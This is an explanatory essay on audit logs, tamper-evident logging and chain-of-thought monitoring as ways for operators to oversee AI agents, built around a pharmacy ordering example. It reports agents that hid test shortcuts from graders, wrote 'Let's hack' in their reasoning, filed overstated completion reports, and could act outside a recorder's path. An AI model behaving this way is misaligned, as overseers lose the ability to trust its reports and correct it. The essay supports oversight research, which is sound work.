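# Audit logs as an oversight channel: how operators can reliably read what an automated system records about its own decisions

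## What automated systems record and why operators rely on it

An audit log is a record that lets someone check afterwards what a person or a machine did. Accountants and hospitals kept such records long before computers made decisions, and trading programs, industrial controllers and AI agents now produce them too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by making tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or use another program. The operator of any of these systems is the person or organisation responsible for it while it runs. Operators seldom see a decision as it happens, so they usually have to judge it from the record.

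Suppose a hospital pharmacy lets an AI agent order its stock. Each night the agent reads the stock database, estimates demand and sends orders to a wholesaler. One Monday the pharmacy opens with 680 vials of an antibiotic, and the wards use 60, which is normal. That afternoon a technician sends 540 vials of another medicine to a neighbouring hospital but records them under the antibiotic's code. The database now shows 80 vials of the antibiotic, while the shelf holds 620. The agent treats the whole 600-vial drop as one day's demand and orders a week's supply at that rate, which is 4,200 vials instead of the usual 420.

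### Why operators fall back on records

Nobody is watching the pharmacy's agent at 2:15 in the morning, and with faster systems, watching would hardly help. On 1 August 2012, an automated router at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's settlement order, the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but that account collected positions from several sources, and they could not quickly work out where these were coming from.

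AI agents act more slowly than a trading router, but step-by-step approval is becoming less common there too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it, but by stepping in when something looked wrong rather than by approving each step. The figures cover one company's product, and long runs are the exception, since the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the long runs leave the most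 to check. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), which presents a system for reviewing agent sessions, argues more generally that as agents do more work faster, the bottleneck moves from producing output to auditing it.

Other harm takes longer to show. The pharmacy learns of its order when the pallets arrive on Thursday, and of the full cost when unused vials expire, perhaps a year later. By then the log may be gone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) observes that the European Union's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up in small steps. An operator cannot create the record afterwards, so someone has to decide in advance what to capture.

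Somebody also has to answer for the loss. It could be the technician who typed the wrong code, the hospital that set no ceiling on orders, the vendor whose forecasting rule treated a bookkeeping error as demand, or the wholesaler that accepted ten times the usual quantity without phoning to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such disputes to three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that an agent system can be accountable only if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to answer them. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters in practice when part of the evidence is missing, as when a log identifies the agent that made a call but not the person or other agent that delegated the task.

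Finally, operators need records to fix what goes wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, take aviation as a model, where investigators trace an accident from the unsafe act back through its preconditions and supervision to the organisation. The outcome alone doesn't allow this, and it can lead operators to fix the wrong thing, such as the agent when the fault is in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Once they removed those tasks, the average rate at which models solved a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

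### The kinds of record and who writes them

Records differ mainly in who or what writes them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that a coding agent writes its own plan and final report, while the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model, logs each tool call as the agent makes it. Anything the system writes about its actions or reasons is its own account. An independent record comes from something other than the system it describes. The scaffold's log is nearly independent, and the wholesaler's order book or a pharmacist's hand count of vials is fully so.

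| Record | Who writes it | Question it can answer | What it holds on the pharmacy order | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event log: a time-ordered list of what a system did | Ordinary software, automatically, as events happen | What did the system do, and when? | 02:14, stock read: 80. 02:15, order sent: 4,200. 02:15, wholesaler accepted. | Why 4,200; what stood on the shelf |
| Transcript: the full record of an agent's run, with instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results | The same software, which gathers text from operator, agent and tools | What did the agent have to work with at each step? | The instruction to keep a week's supply, two days' stock figures, the reasoning, the order | The technician's slip, which happened outside the run |
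| Chain of thought: the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action | The agent's model | What reasoning did the model write down before acting? | "Use has risen to 600 a day. Order seven days' supply." | Whether this text really produced the figure |
| Annotation field: a space in a record for the system's reason for an action | The agent | What reason does the agent give for this order? | "Routine demand" | The jump from 60 to 600 |
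| Completion report: the agent's message once a task is finished | The agent | What does the agent claim to have done? | "All orders placed. The pharmacy is fully stocked for the week." | The quantity, and any doubt about it |
| Post-event analysis: a later reconstruction of what happened and why | People, often with software to help them | What went wrong, and what should change? | A wrong code, a forecast with no check on sudden jumps, an order form with no ceiling | Whatever no earlier record captured |

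The transcript mixes both sorts of authorship, so it is harder to read than its name suggests. Kirgis and colleagues sort its contents by the component that produces them, which in their setting is the test, the scaffold or the model. They warn that it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because its instructions come from several places. In the pharmacy, an investigator would want to know whether the instruction "keep a week's supply" came from the hospital or from the vendor's default settings.

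The chain of thought is the part of the transcript most likely to make a pharmacist stop. It contains the figure of 600 a day in plain words, next to the conclusion the agent drew from it. Ezell and colleagues value such text because it can expose a false assumption before the agent acts on it, but they add that the written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that led to the action. The annotation field gives the agent's reason in two words and omits the figure.

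More people read an agent's completion report than its transcript, but the report covers little of the work. Across 5,851 real coding sessions with 355,942 tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model standing in for a human reader could recover roughly a fifth of the action log from the report alone. A low share is not a fault in itself, because nobody wants to hear about every file an agent opened, but the choice of what to omit can be. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what a reader can establish from the report with what the full record supports, and omission was the largest part of the gap for every agent in the comparison. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes another pattern, in which the agent took an action but the report claims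 a broader outcome than that action established. The pharmacy's agent, for example, placed its orders but reported "Fully stocked for the week" without checking the shelves.

Post-event analysis combines the other records. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, such as training and design; contextual factors, such as the agent's task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, meaning observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts. The last term doesn't assume a human-like mind. In the pharmacy order, the system factor was a forecast without a check on sudden jumps, the contextual factor was a false figure in the database, and the cognitive error was the agent mistaking a bookkeeping drop for demand. Each needs a different repair. Analyses also lose detail, especially when summarized. In the regulator's order on Knight, the figure of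 over 4 million refers to executed trades, but in the SEC (2013) press release from the same day, it refers to orders sent, which are not the same as trades.

### Five properties of a record

People who call a record "reliable" may mean any of five things, and a record can have some of them without the others.

A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was made. One way to make later changes visible is a hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it. The pharmacy's event log would pass any test for such changes. The entry "stock read: 80" is exactly what the software wrote at 02:14, and the database did hold 80.

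It is still the wrong number of vials. The record lacks accuracy at entry, which means that an entry is true when it is written. Knight had a similar problem. The SEC found that the tool its staff used to monitor positions fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate that morning. Protection against later tampering does not correct an entry that was false from the start, and may lead people to trust it more than they should.

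Completeness means that no relevant event is missing. Suppose the hospital requires a pharmacist to approve any order above 1,000 vials, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor then cannot tell a breach from a properly approved order. Nian and colleagues state this formally. If every entry that could settle a rule lacks a field the rule depends on, the outcome is undecided rather than "comply" or "violate", however many events the log contains. They also describe a subtler gap. If a policy check blocks an agent's first attempt, and the agent changes the order and tries again, a log with only the final order makes the retry look like a clean first attempt. A blank may also mean either that a step did not happen or that it went unrecorded. They leave that ambiguity unresolved, though explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help.

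Faithfulness applies only to stated reasons. A reason is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision. "Routine demand" is unfaithful if the agent acted on an apparent tenfold jump. The chain of thought may well be faithful even though its premise is false, because the agent may really have ordered 4,200 vials based on a figure of 600 a day. Sometimes a sound justification is unfaithful because something else produced the decision. Integrity checks cannot detect this, and neither can the event log alone, because it records the act and not what led to it.

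A record is legible if its readers can find what matters and understand it with the time and knowledge they have. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tasks averaged about 1,300 events each, and the full record ran to about 570,000 characters per task for one model and 710,000 for the other. That is between fifty and eighty times the length of what the report's reader had to read. Readers also need enough background knowledge to interpret the record. Knight's monitoring tool did not display the limits for each account, so anyone using it had to know them by heart. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows the usual figure would be alarmed by the line "order sent: 4,200", but an IT auditor would not know how to interpret it without that figure.

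### How much an entry should change the reader's mind

An operator who reads an entry wants to know whether to worry. The likelihood ratio measures how far the entry helps. It is the probability of seeing that entry if something went wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if nothing did:

likelihood ratio = P(entry | something went wrong) ÷ P(entry | nothing went wrong)

The reader multiplies the prior odds of a fault by this ratio to get the odds after reading the entry. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and an entry is more informative the further its ratio is from 1 in either direction.

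Suppose that 1% of the pharmacy's orders are faulty, and that the agent writes "routine demand" on 90% of faulty orders and 95% of sound ones. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound, so the note appears on 90 faulty orders and 9,405 sound ones. The chance that an order with the note is faulty is 90 in 9,495, or about 0.9%. That is close to the 1% rate for all orders, so the reader learns almost nothing from the note.

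Suppose a pharmacist counts the stock on the shelf and it doesn't match the database. If this happens with 60% of faulty orders and 2% of sound ones, a ratio of 30, then among the same 10,000 orders there are mismatches on 60 faulty and 198 sound ones. A mismatch therefore raises the chance of a fault to 60 in 258, or about 23%. Roughly three in four alarms are still false, but a pharmacist can investigate 258 orders, while nobody could investigate all 10,000. A matching count, with a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.98, lowers the chance of a fault to about 0.4%.

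The ratio depends on both the entry and the kind of fault. A shelf count is good at exposing a false stock figure but useless for detecting that the agent ordered the wrong medicine. A report that leaves out many of the agent's actions also gives little warning of a fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the share of actions an agent reported did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction, which suggests a ratio near 1.

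Someone also has to read an informative entry. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Such a message is unlikely on a normal morning, so its ratio was probably high. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the SEC found that staff generally did not review them.

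### Three views of which records deserve trust

One view is that operators should rely on records the system can neither write nor change, like those of a flight recorder. In the pharmacy, these are the shelf count and the wholesaler's order book. A rival view is that such records show what the system did but not why, so operators should read the system's own account, above all its chain of thought, where the mistaken 600 was clearly visible. A third view is that any record becomes less useful once it affects the system's reward. The 90% and 95% in the example describe how the agent writes today. If training favours agents whose notes raise no queries, the agent may come to write "routine demand" on every order, faulty or not.

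These views differ on five questions. Does the system's account match what it did and why? How does training pressure affect that account? Can operators keep the record out of the system's reach? Can reviewers find what matters in very large records? Who keeps the records, and who can demand to see them?

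## The case for records the system cannot write or change

Security engineers and accident investigators count a record as evidence about a system only if that system could neither write it nor change it afterwards. Shareholders likewise have auditors check a company's accounts instead of taking the managers' word for them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) draw the same comparison for AI agents in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They argue that society needs to know who uses these agents, where, why and how, and they assess activity logs as one way of finding out, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring. They don't call for immediate adoption, because they want to better understand how such measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power.

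The likelihood ratio explains the rule's appeal. The agent's own note on an order had a ratio near 1, whereas the wholesaler's order book shows 4,200 vials whatever the agent writes. Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. The agent's own report that a step failed is still informative, because the agent rarely writes such entries when nothing has gone wrong.

### The flight recorder as a model

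A large airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores readings such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds from the flight deck. Both run automatically during the flight and write to memory inside a housing that can survive impact and fire. The pilots cannot enter or correct a reading. After an accident, a government investigator normally takes charge of the memory and so doesn't have to rely on the airline's account of what it contains.

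*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs the actions of AI agents and is named after the aircraft device. The two serve the same purpose, but a log file has no steel housing to protect it, and anyone with enough access to the computer can rewrite it without leaving a trace. Engineers therefore protect the log by choosing where to place the recorder, using cryptography and having other people hold copies.

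### Placing the recorder between decision and action

The agent's decision to order 4,200 vials starts as text. Other software must turn that text into a message to the wholesaler before anything happens, and a recorder can copy the request in between. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) organises its review of agent security around this moment. It applies the old principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every attempted access when it happens instead of granting broad permission at the start.

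A recorder in this position writes down the tool, the exact arguments and the time before it passes the request on, then adds a second entry with the result. So if a policy check blocks the order or the wholesaler's server crashes, the log still contains the attempt, and a request without a result shows the reader where to look.

The wholesaler can also keep a record at the other end. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each service an agent calls should record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Their proposal is an individual draft, still in progress, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. In one of their examples, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Three agents were involved, one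 each for the traveller, a booking agency and an airline. Without linked records from all three, the traveller cannot tell which agent was at fault.

### Storage that accepts only additions

Next, the recorder needs storage that accepts new entries but no corrections. Access rules can enforce this up to a point, but an administrator can usually change the rules. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and even a small change to the text produces a different value. Each link in the chain combines the previous hash with the new entry:

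h_i = H(h_(i−1) || m_i)

Here m_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the recorder joins the two pieces end to end before hashing them.

A toy example shows the effect with numbers that can be checked by hand. Each entry's "hash" is 31 times the previous hash plus the figure in the new entry, reduced to its remainder after division by 997. The starting value is 0. Suppose someone later changes the second entry from 4,200 vials to 420.

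| Entry | Original figure | Stored hash | Figure after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stock read | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2. Order sent | 4,200 | 698 | 420 | 906 |
| 3. Order accepted | 4,200 | 913 | 4,200 | 382 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 906 at the second entry, where the log has 698. Replacing the stored 698 with 906 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could also replace the third entry's hash, producing a consistent chain that ends in 382. Only a reader who had noted the original final value, 913, could detect the change.

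The toy function is useless for security, because an order for 5,197 vials would also give 698. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) presents an authorization service that runs on a different machine from the agent and records its decisions in a chain of this kind. Each row also has a sequence number, so the checking program can distinguish a missing row from an altered one. Permanent logs may hold personal data for longer than they should, so when the retention period ends, the service erases the encrypted contents of old rows but keeps the rows, which still show that each decision was made and what its outcome was. An auditor can still verify the chain after the erasure because the hashes cover digests of the contents.

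### Keys that the logging machine no longer holds

Anyone can recompute a plain hash chain. To stop an intruder from doing so unnoticed, engineers use a secret key to give each entry a message authentication code, a check value that only someone with the key can produce. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, and an intruder who takes over the machine gets it too.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee gave the solution its name in 1997. A log has forward integrity if someone who takes over the machine today cannot change yesterday's entries without detection. The best-known method comes from Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a key A_0 and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry it computes the next key from the current one and destroys the current one:

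A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

Each key is easy to compute from the one before it, but computing an earlier key from a later one is infeasible. An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot recover any earlier key. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can compute every key in turn and check the whole log. A small gap remains, because an intruder who breaks in after the logging machine writes an entry but before it replaces the key can still alter that entry.

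Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no method protects entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They also note that cryptography can reveal deletion but can't prevent it. Prevention takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. None of this is necessary, they add, if the machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there immediately. Many AI agents already work through a network connection, so their operators will often be able to use this simpler solution.

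### Copies with an outside party

So far the aim has been to protect the operator, but sometimes the operator is under suspicion. If the hospital and the wholesaler go to court over the 4,200 vials, the hospital's log proves little as long as the hospital controls the keys, the storage and the checking program. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes an evidence system for agents, notes that an append-only log run in the same trust domain as the agent may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

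The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone else. In the toy example, if the hospital sends 913 to an independent party at 02:16, it can't later present a log that ends in 382. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using a transparency log, a list that accepts only additions and issues a receipt for each one. Where one such log might be compromised, they suggest registering records with several and comparing them. The law partly determines which outside parties may demand the underlying records.

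A plain hash chain is awkward for outside readers, because proving that one entry belongs to the log can mean going through a great many others. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, use a tree instead. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs those results, and continues until a single value remains, the root. With eight entries, a reader who already has the root needs only three further hashes to check one entry: that of the entry beside it, that of the neighbouring pair and that of the other half of the tree. Each doubling of the log adds one hash:

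hashes in the proof = log₂(number of entries)

A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype produced a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, where a classic hash chain might need 800 MB. The tree also lets the logger prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, without resending all of it.

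Their design doesn't assume that the logger was ever honest, whereas forward integrity assumes it was honest until a takeover. That makes their design better suited to cases where the operator's honesty is in dispute, but it depends on people checking the log. If the logger can predict that nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry undetected. At least one honest auditor has to compare the roots over time, so a hospital gains little from filing a root every night if nobody looks at it again. Auditors also have to compare their roots with each other, in case the logger gives different people different versions.

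Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the options for the outside party and find that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. If the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A blockchain is useful mainly when no such agreement exists. In the study, recording one hash for every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The hospital and its wholesaler already have a contract and could name a neutral party in it.

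Storing a hash of the log on the ledger protects privacy because the hash reveals nothing about the content. But if the hospital loses the log, it cannot recover the contents from the 32-byte hash. An operator who wants the record itself to survive has to keep a full copy elsewhere, encrypted if it holds sensitive data.

### What *Auditable Agents* tested

Nian and colleagues combine these ideas into five dimensions of an auditable system. Action recoverability, policy checkability and responsibility attribution correspond to their three questions: what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who was responsible. Lifecycle coverage concerns the context of each action, including retries and approvals, and evidence integrity concerns whether an auditor can trust the record. Each dimension has its own measures. A log that contains "order sent" but omits the quantity scores well on the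 share of actions it covers but badly on the share of necessary details it preserves.

They grade integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone can change an entry undetected. Level 1 storage prevents deletion and reordering, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that made it. They call integrity foundational because a failure there undermines the other four dimensions. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any such protection.

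One test of whether a recorder of this sort is practical used Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis also signs and chains its records, which puts them at level 3. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A user would hardly notice this, because a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

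The test is good evidence that recording at this point adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an even smaller median overhead of about 48 microseconds per event, but for logging alone, without Aegis's network round trip and policy checks. The test is weaker evidence that Aegis protects against attacks. Aegis's developers chose the 48 attacks themselves, and even if those had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. The developers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

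Most importantly for an operator, nobody in the study used the records of a real incident to work out what had happened and who was responsible. The paper lists this complete audit as future work. It also gives no guidance on what score is high enough on each dimension, and it covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "orders above 1,000 vials need approval", not vague ones like "order sensibly".

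### False data at entry

None of these protections would have corrected the pharmacy's false stock figure. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit. A client of their system can insert garbage, and the system guarantees only that nobody can hide or change an event once it has been correctly inserted.

A false reading can still be useful. When ice blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the data recorder stored airspeeds far below the aircraft's real speed. Investigators learned from those readings what the instruments had been showing the crew. Similarly, the figure of 80 explains the order, provided the reader learns from another source that it was false.

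The remedy is therefore a second source that doesn't share the first one's faults, such as a shelf count. Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe attestation, which ties a record to evidence of which software was running and how it was configured. This can reveal that someone has replaced the recorder, but not that a technician's code is wrong.

### A missing end

Swissair flight 111 caught fire in September 1998, and both flight recorders stopped about six minutes before the aircraft hit the sea off Nova Scotia, so investigators had no recording of those last minutes. Canada's Transportation Safety Board recommended that cockpit voice recorders have their own power supply for ten minutes after the normal supply fails. Older aircraft continued to fly without this backup power, and in December 2024 both recorders on a Jeju Air Boeing 737 stopped about four minutes before it crashed at Muan in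 South Korea.

Logs can fail in the same way, and the loss is harder to spot because there is no wreckage to show that more must have happened. Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only if a later one survives, so a log that has lost everything after entry 3 looks complete. Schneier and Kelsey solve this for logs that end normally. The machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so nobody can remove the end and forge a convincing new one. A log without a closing entry is therefore suspicious.

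An agent that runs for months rarely closes its log, so it needs a regular signal as well. Suppose the pharmacy's recorder sends a numbered "still running" message to an outside server every minute. If the last one arrives at 02:15, the reader knows the record stopped then and won't mistake the lack of later entries for a quiet night. The signal doesn't recover the lost entries, but an operator who copies the log every minute can lose at most about a minute of it, rather than the whole day that could be lost with nightly copies.

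Reconstructing a record afterwards is a poor substitute for keeping one that the system cannot change. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent produces, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. When all agent identifiers were removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, although the comparison methods reached at most 4%. Even when the method correctly identifies who wrote a text, it can't restore an order that wasn't recorded or repair a record that someone has altered.

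### Actions outside the recorded path

A recorder captures only what passes through it. If the agent can also reach the wholesaler through a web browser that the recorder doesn't cover, an order placed there leaves no entry, and every check on the log will still succeed. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of recorded events, but they state that completeness is not a goal of their system, so some events may never reach the recorder. Their prototype detected all the edits, deletions, reorderings and conflicting versions in the tests, but that result doesn't apply to actions that never entered the log.

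The gap widens when an agent starts other agents to do part of the work, because, as Chan and colleagues note, there is no established method for telling when this has happened. A related weakness of Aegis is that it records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

Operators can reduce unrecorded actions by making the recorded path the only one that works. If the recorder holds the password for the wholesaler's system and the agent doesn't, the agent cannot place an order without leaving an entry. Operators can also compare the log with outside records. An invoice for an order missing from the log reveals an unrecorded action, even if nobody has altered the log. This comparison works only for actions that involve another party who keeps honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened,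 or if the operators in all the roles collude. Tool-call records can also be false, which raises the separate question of whether operators can keep a record out of the system's reach.

### Silence about reasons

Readers of an event log have to infer the reason for an action. For the pharmacy order, they could do so from two days' stock figures because the decision followed simple arithmetic. If the agent had chosen between suppliers after reading twenty pages of correspondence, the log would show the choice and the documents the agent had opened, but readers would have to guess how the documents affected the choice.

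The designers disagree about whether to record the model's chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out and record only the action the model proposed. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Kühlewind and Birkholz include the chain of thought in their proposed record format where the model exposes it.

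Aviation has long kept both kinds of record. The data recorder shows what the aircraft did, and the voice recorder captures what the pilots said to each other at the time, which often explains control movements that would otherwise make no sense. The pilots can't edit that recording, but they supply its content. A recorder can preserve an agent's chain of thought in the same way, as an exact copy that nobody can change unnoticed. That copy would prove what the model wrote at 02:15, but not that the text was the reason for the order.

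## The case for reading the system's own account of its reasons

The pharmacy's agent wrote "Use has risen to 600 a day" before it sent its order, so a pharmacist who read that line in time could have held the order. Supporters of reading the system's own account argue that only this account can show an intention before harm occurs, or distinguish a mistake from a deliberate shortcut.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has 41 authors, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the case for monitoring a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The paper cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. Models that only pretend to share their operators' goals often reveal this in the chain of thought too, even when they have done nothing harmful that would appear in the event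 log. Because monitoring misses some misbehaviour, the paper recommends that developers use it alongside other methods. OpenAI likewise treats it as one of several protections, along with safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review.

### Mistake or deliberate shortcut

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each investigated agents that had reached systems outside a security test. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the environment did have internet access, and Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. An event log would show an attack on a stranger's computers. Anthropic concluded that Claude had acted on a false belief, which suggests fixing the test and its instructions.

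When OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of its own agents, it found that some had obtained answers in ways the test did not intend and then tried to hide this from the automated grader. These agents described the deception very explicitly in their chains of thought. Clearer instructions alone would probably not prevent this behavior, because training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

A written belief can also serve as an excuse. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model does not try to deceive it, and they cite Anthropic's later assessment of its incidents. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. A wider sample may help show whether the belief guided Claude's actions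 or only justified them.

### Why models write their reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why useful reasoning appears in a model's text. On hard tasks, a model needs to write out its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, information passes in one direction through a fixed series of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text already written. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. By default, people can understand this text because models learn to use language largely as humans do.

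On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. The pharmacy order is probably an example. It took one subtraction and one multiplication, which a capable model can do without notes, so the model wrote the line about 600 a day out of habit. Korbak and colleagues consider habit a weaker basis for monitoring than necessity. A monitor that relies on it can still catch misbehaviour, but harmless-looking reasoning is then not strong evidence that the model is safe.

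A hard task forces some reasoning into the text, but the incriminating step may be short enough to stay out of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes several levels of necessity instead of a simple yes or no. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms need much reasoning, especially once operators routinely trust agents with important tasks. An agent authorized to buy medicines, for example, can do expensive damage with one line of arithmetic.

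### From reasoning to alarm

A monitor is usually a second language model, often a less capable one. Its instructions describe what to look for. It reads the chain of thought along with material such as the task and the tool calls, then returns a verdict or a score. OpenAI says the targets of its monitors include deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round safeguards. These monitors examine sequences of activity as well as single actions.

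Suppose the hospital uses its monitor to check whether the agent's reasoning relies on an unusual figure that the agent has not checked. The monitor returns a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score at which to raise an alarm. To choose well, the hospital needs past orders with known outcomes. The table uses invented detection rates for 10,000 orders, of which 100 are faulty, as before.

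| Alarm at a score of | Faulty orders caught | Sound orders flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 179 | 45% |
| 40 or more | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 1,085 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more faulty orders and produces 891 more false alarms. That is probably worthwhile if the software has the agent work out the order again after each alarm, but it may not be if a pharmacist has to count vials each time. Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where a second attempt takes few resources.

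An alarm also has to arrive in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be quick enough for an agent that works for days, but it may be too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's, where the firm lost its money in 45 minutes.

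### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Operators who already have the tool calls want to know how much more they would catch by also reading the chain of thought. Researchers measure this by giving the same cases to monitors that see only the actions, only the chain of thought, or both. Suppose that, at equal rates of false alarm, a monitor catches 50 of 100 faulty orders from the actions, 65 from the chain of thought and 75 from both. Since the operator will keep the action log anyway, the chain of thought adds 25 to the 50 already caught. Comparing 65 with 50 would understate the gain, because the two monitors catch partly different faults.

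In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues made an early comparison between monitoring a model's chain of thought and monitoring its actions alone. Korbak and colleagues cite it as evidence that monitors can catch misbehaviour more effectively when they read the chain of thought. The comparison tested models from early 2025 or before, so it supports the claim that reading the chain of thought can help, but not an estimate of how much it helps today.

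In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues followed with *Monitoring Monitorability*, which offers a broader set of tests. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) sets out the design:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's input or environment, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can find evidence that the change influenced the model.
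- Process tests ask whether the monitor can find a valid route to the solution when the model's answer is correct.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

An intervention test needs a baseline because a model may ignore a hint or know the answer already. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes its scoring method from MonitorBench, another set of tests. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with it. At least half of the correct answers with the hint are then due to the hint, because (80 − 40) ÷ 80 = 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30% of those correct answers to the hint, the score is:

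monitorability score = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6

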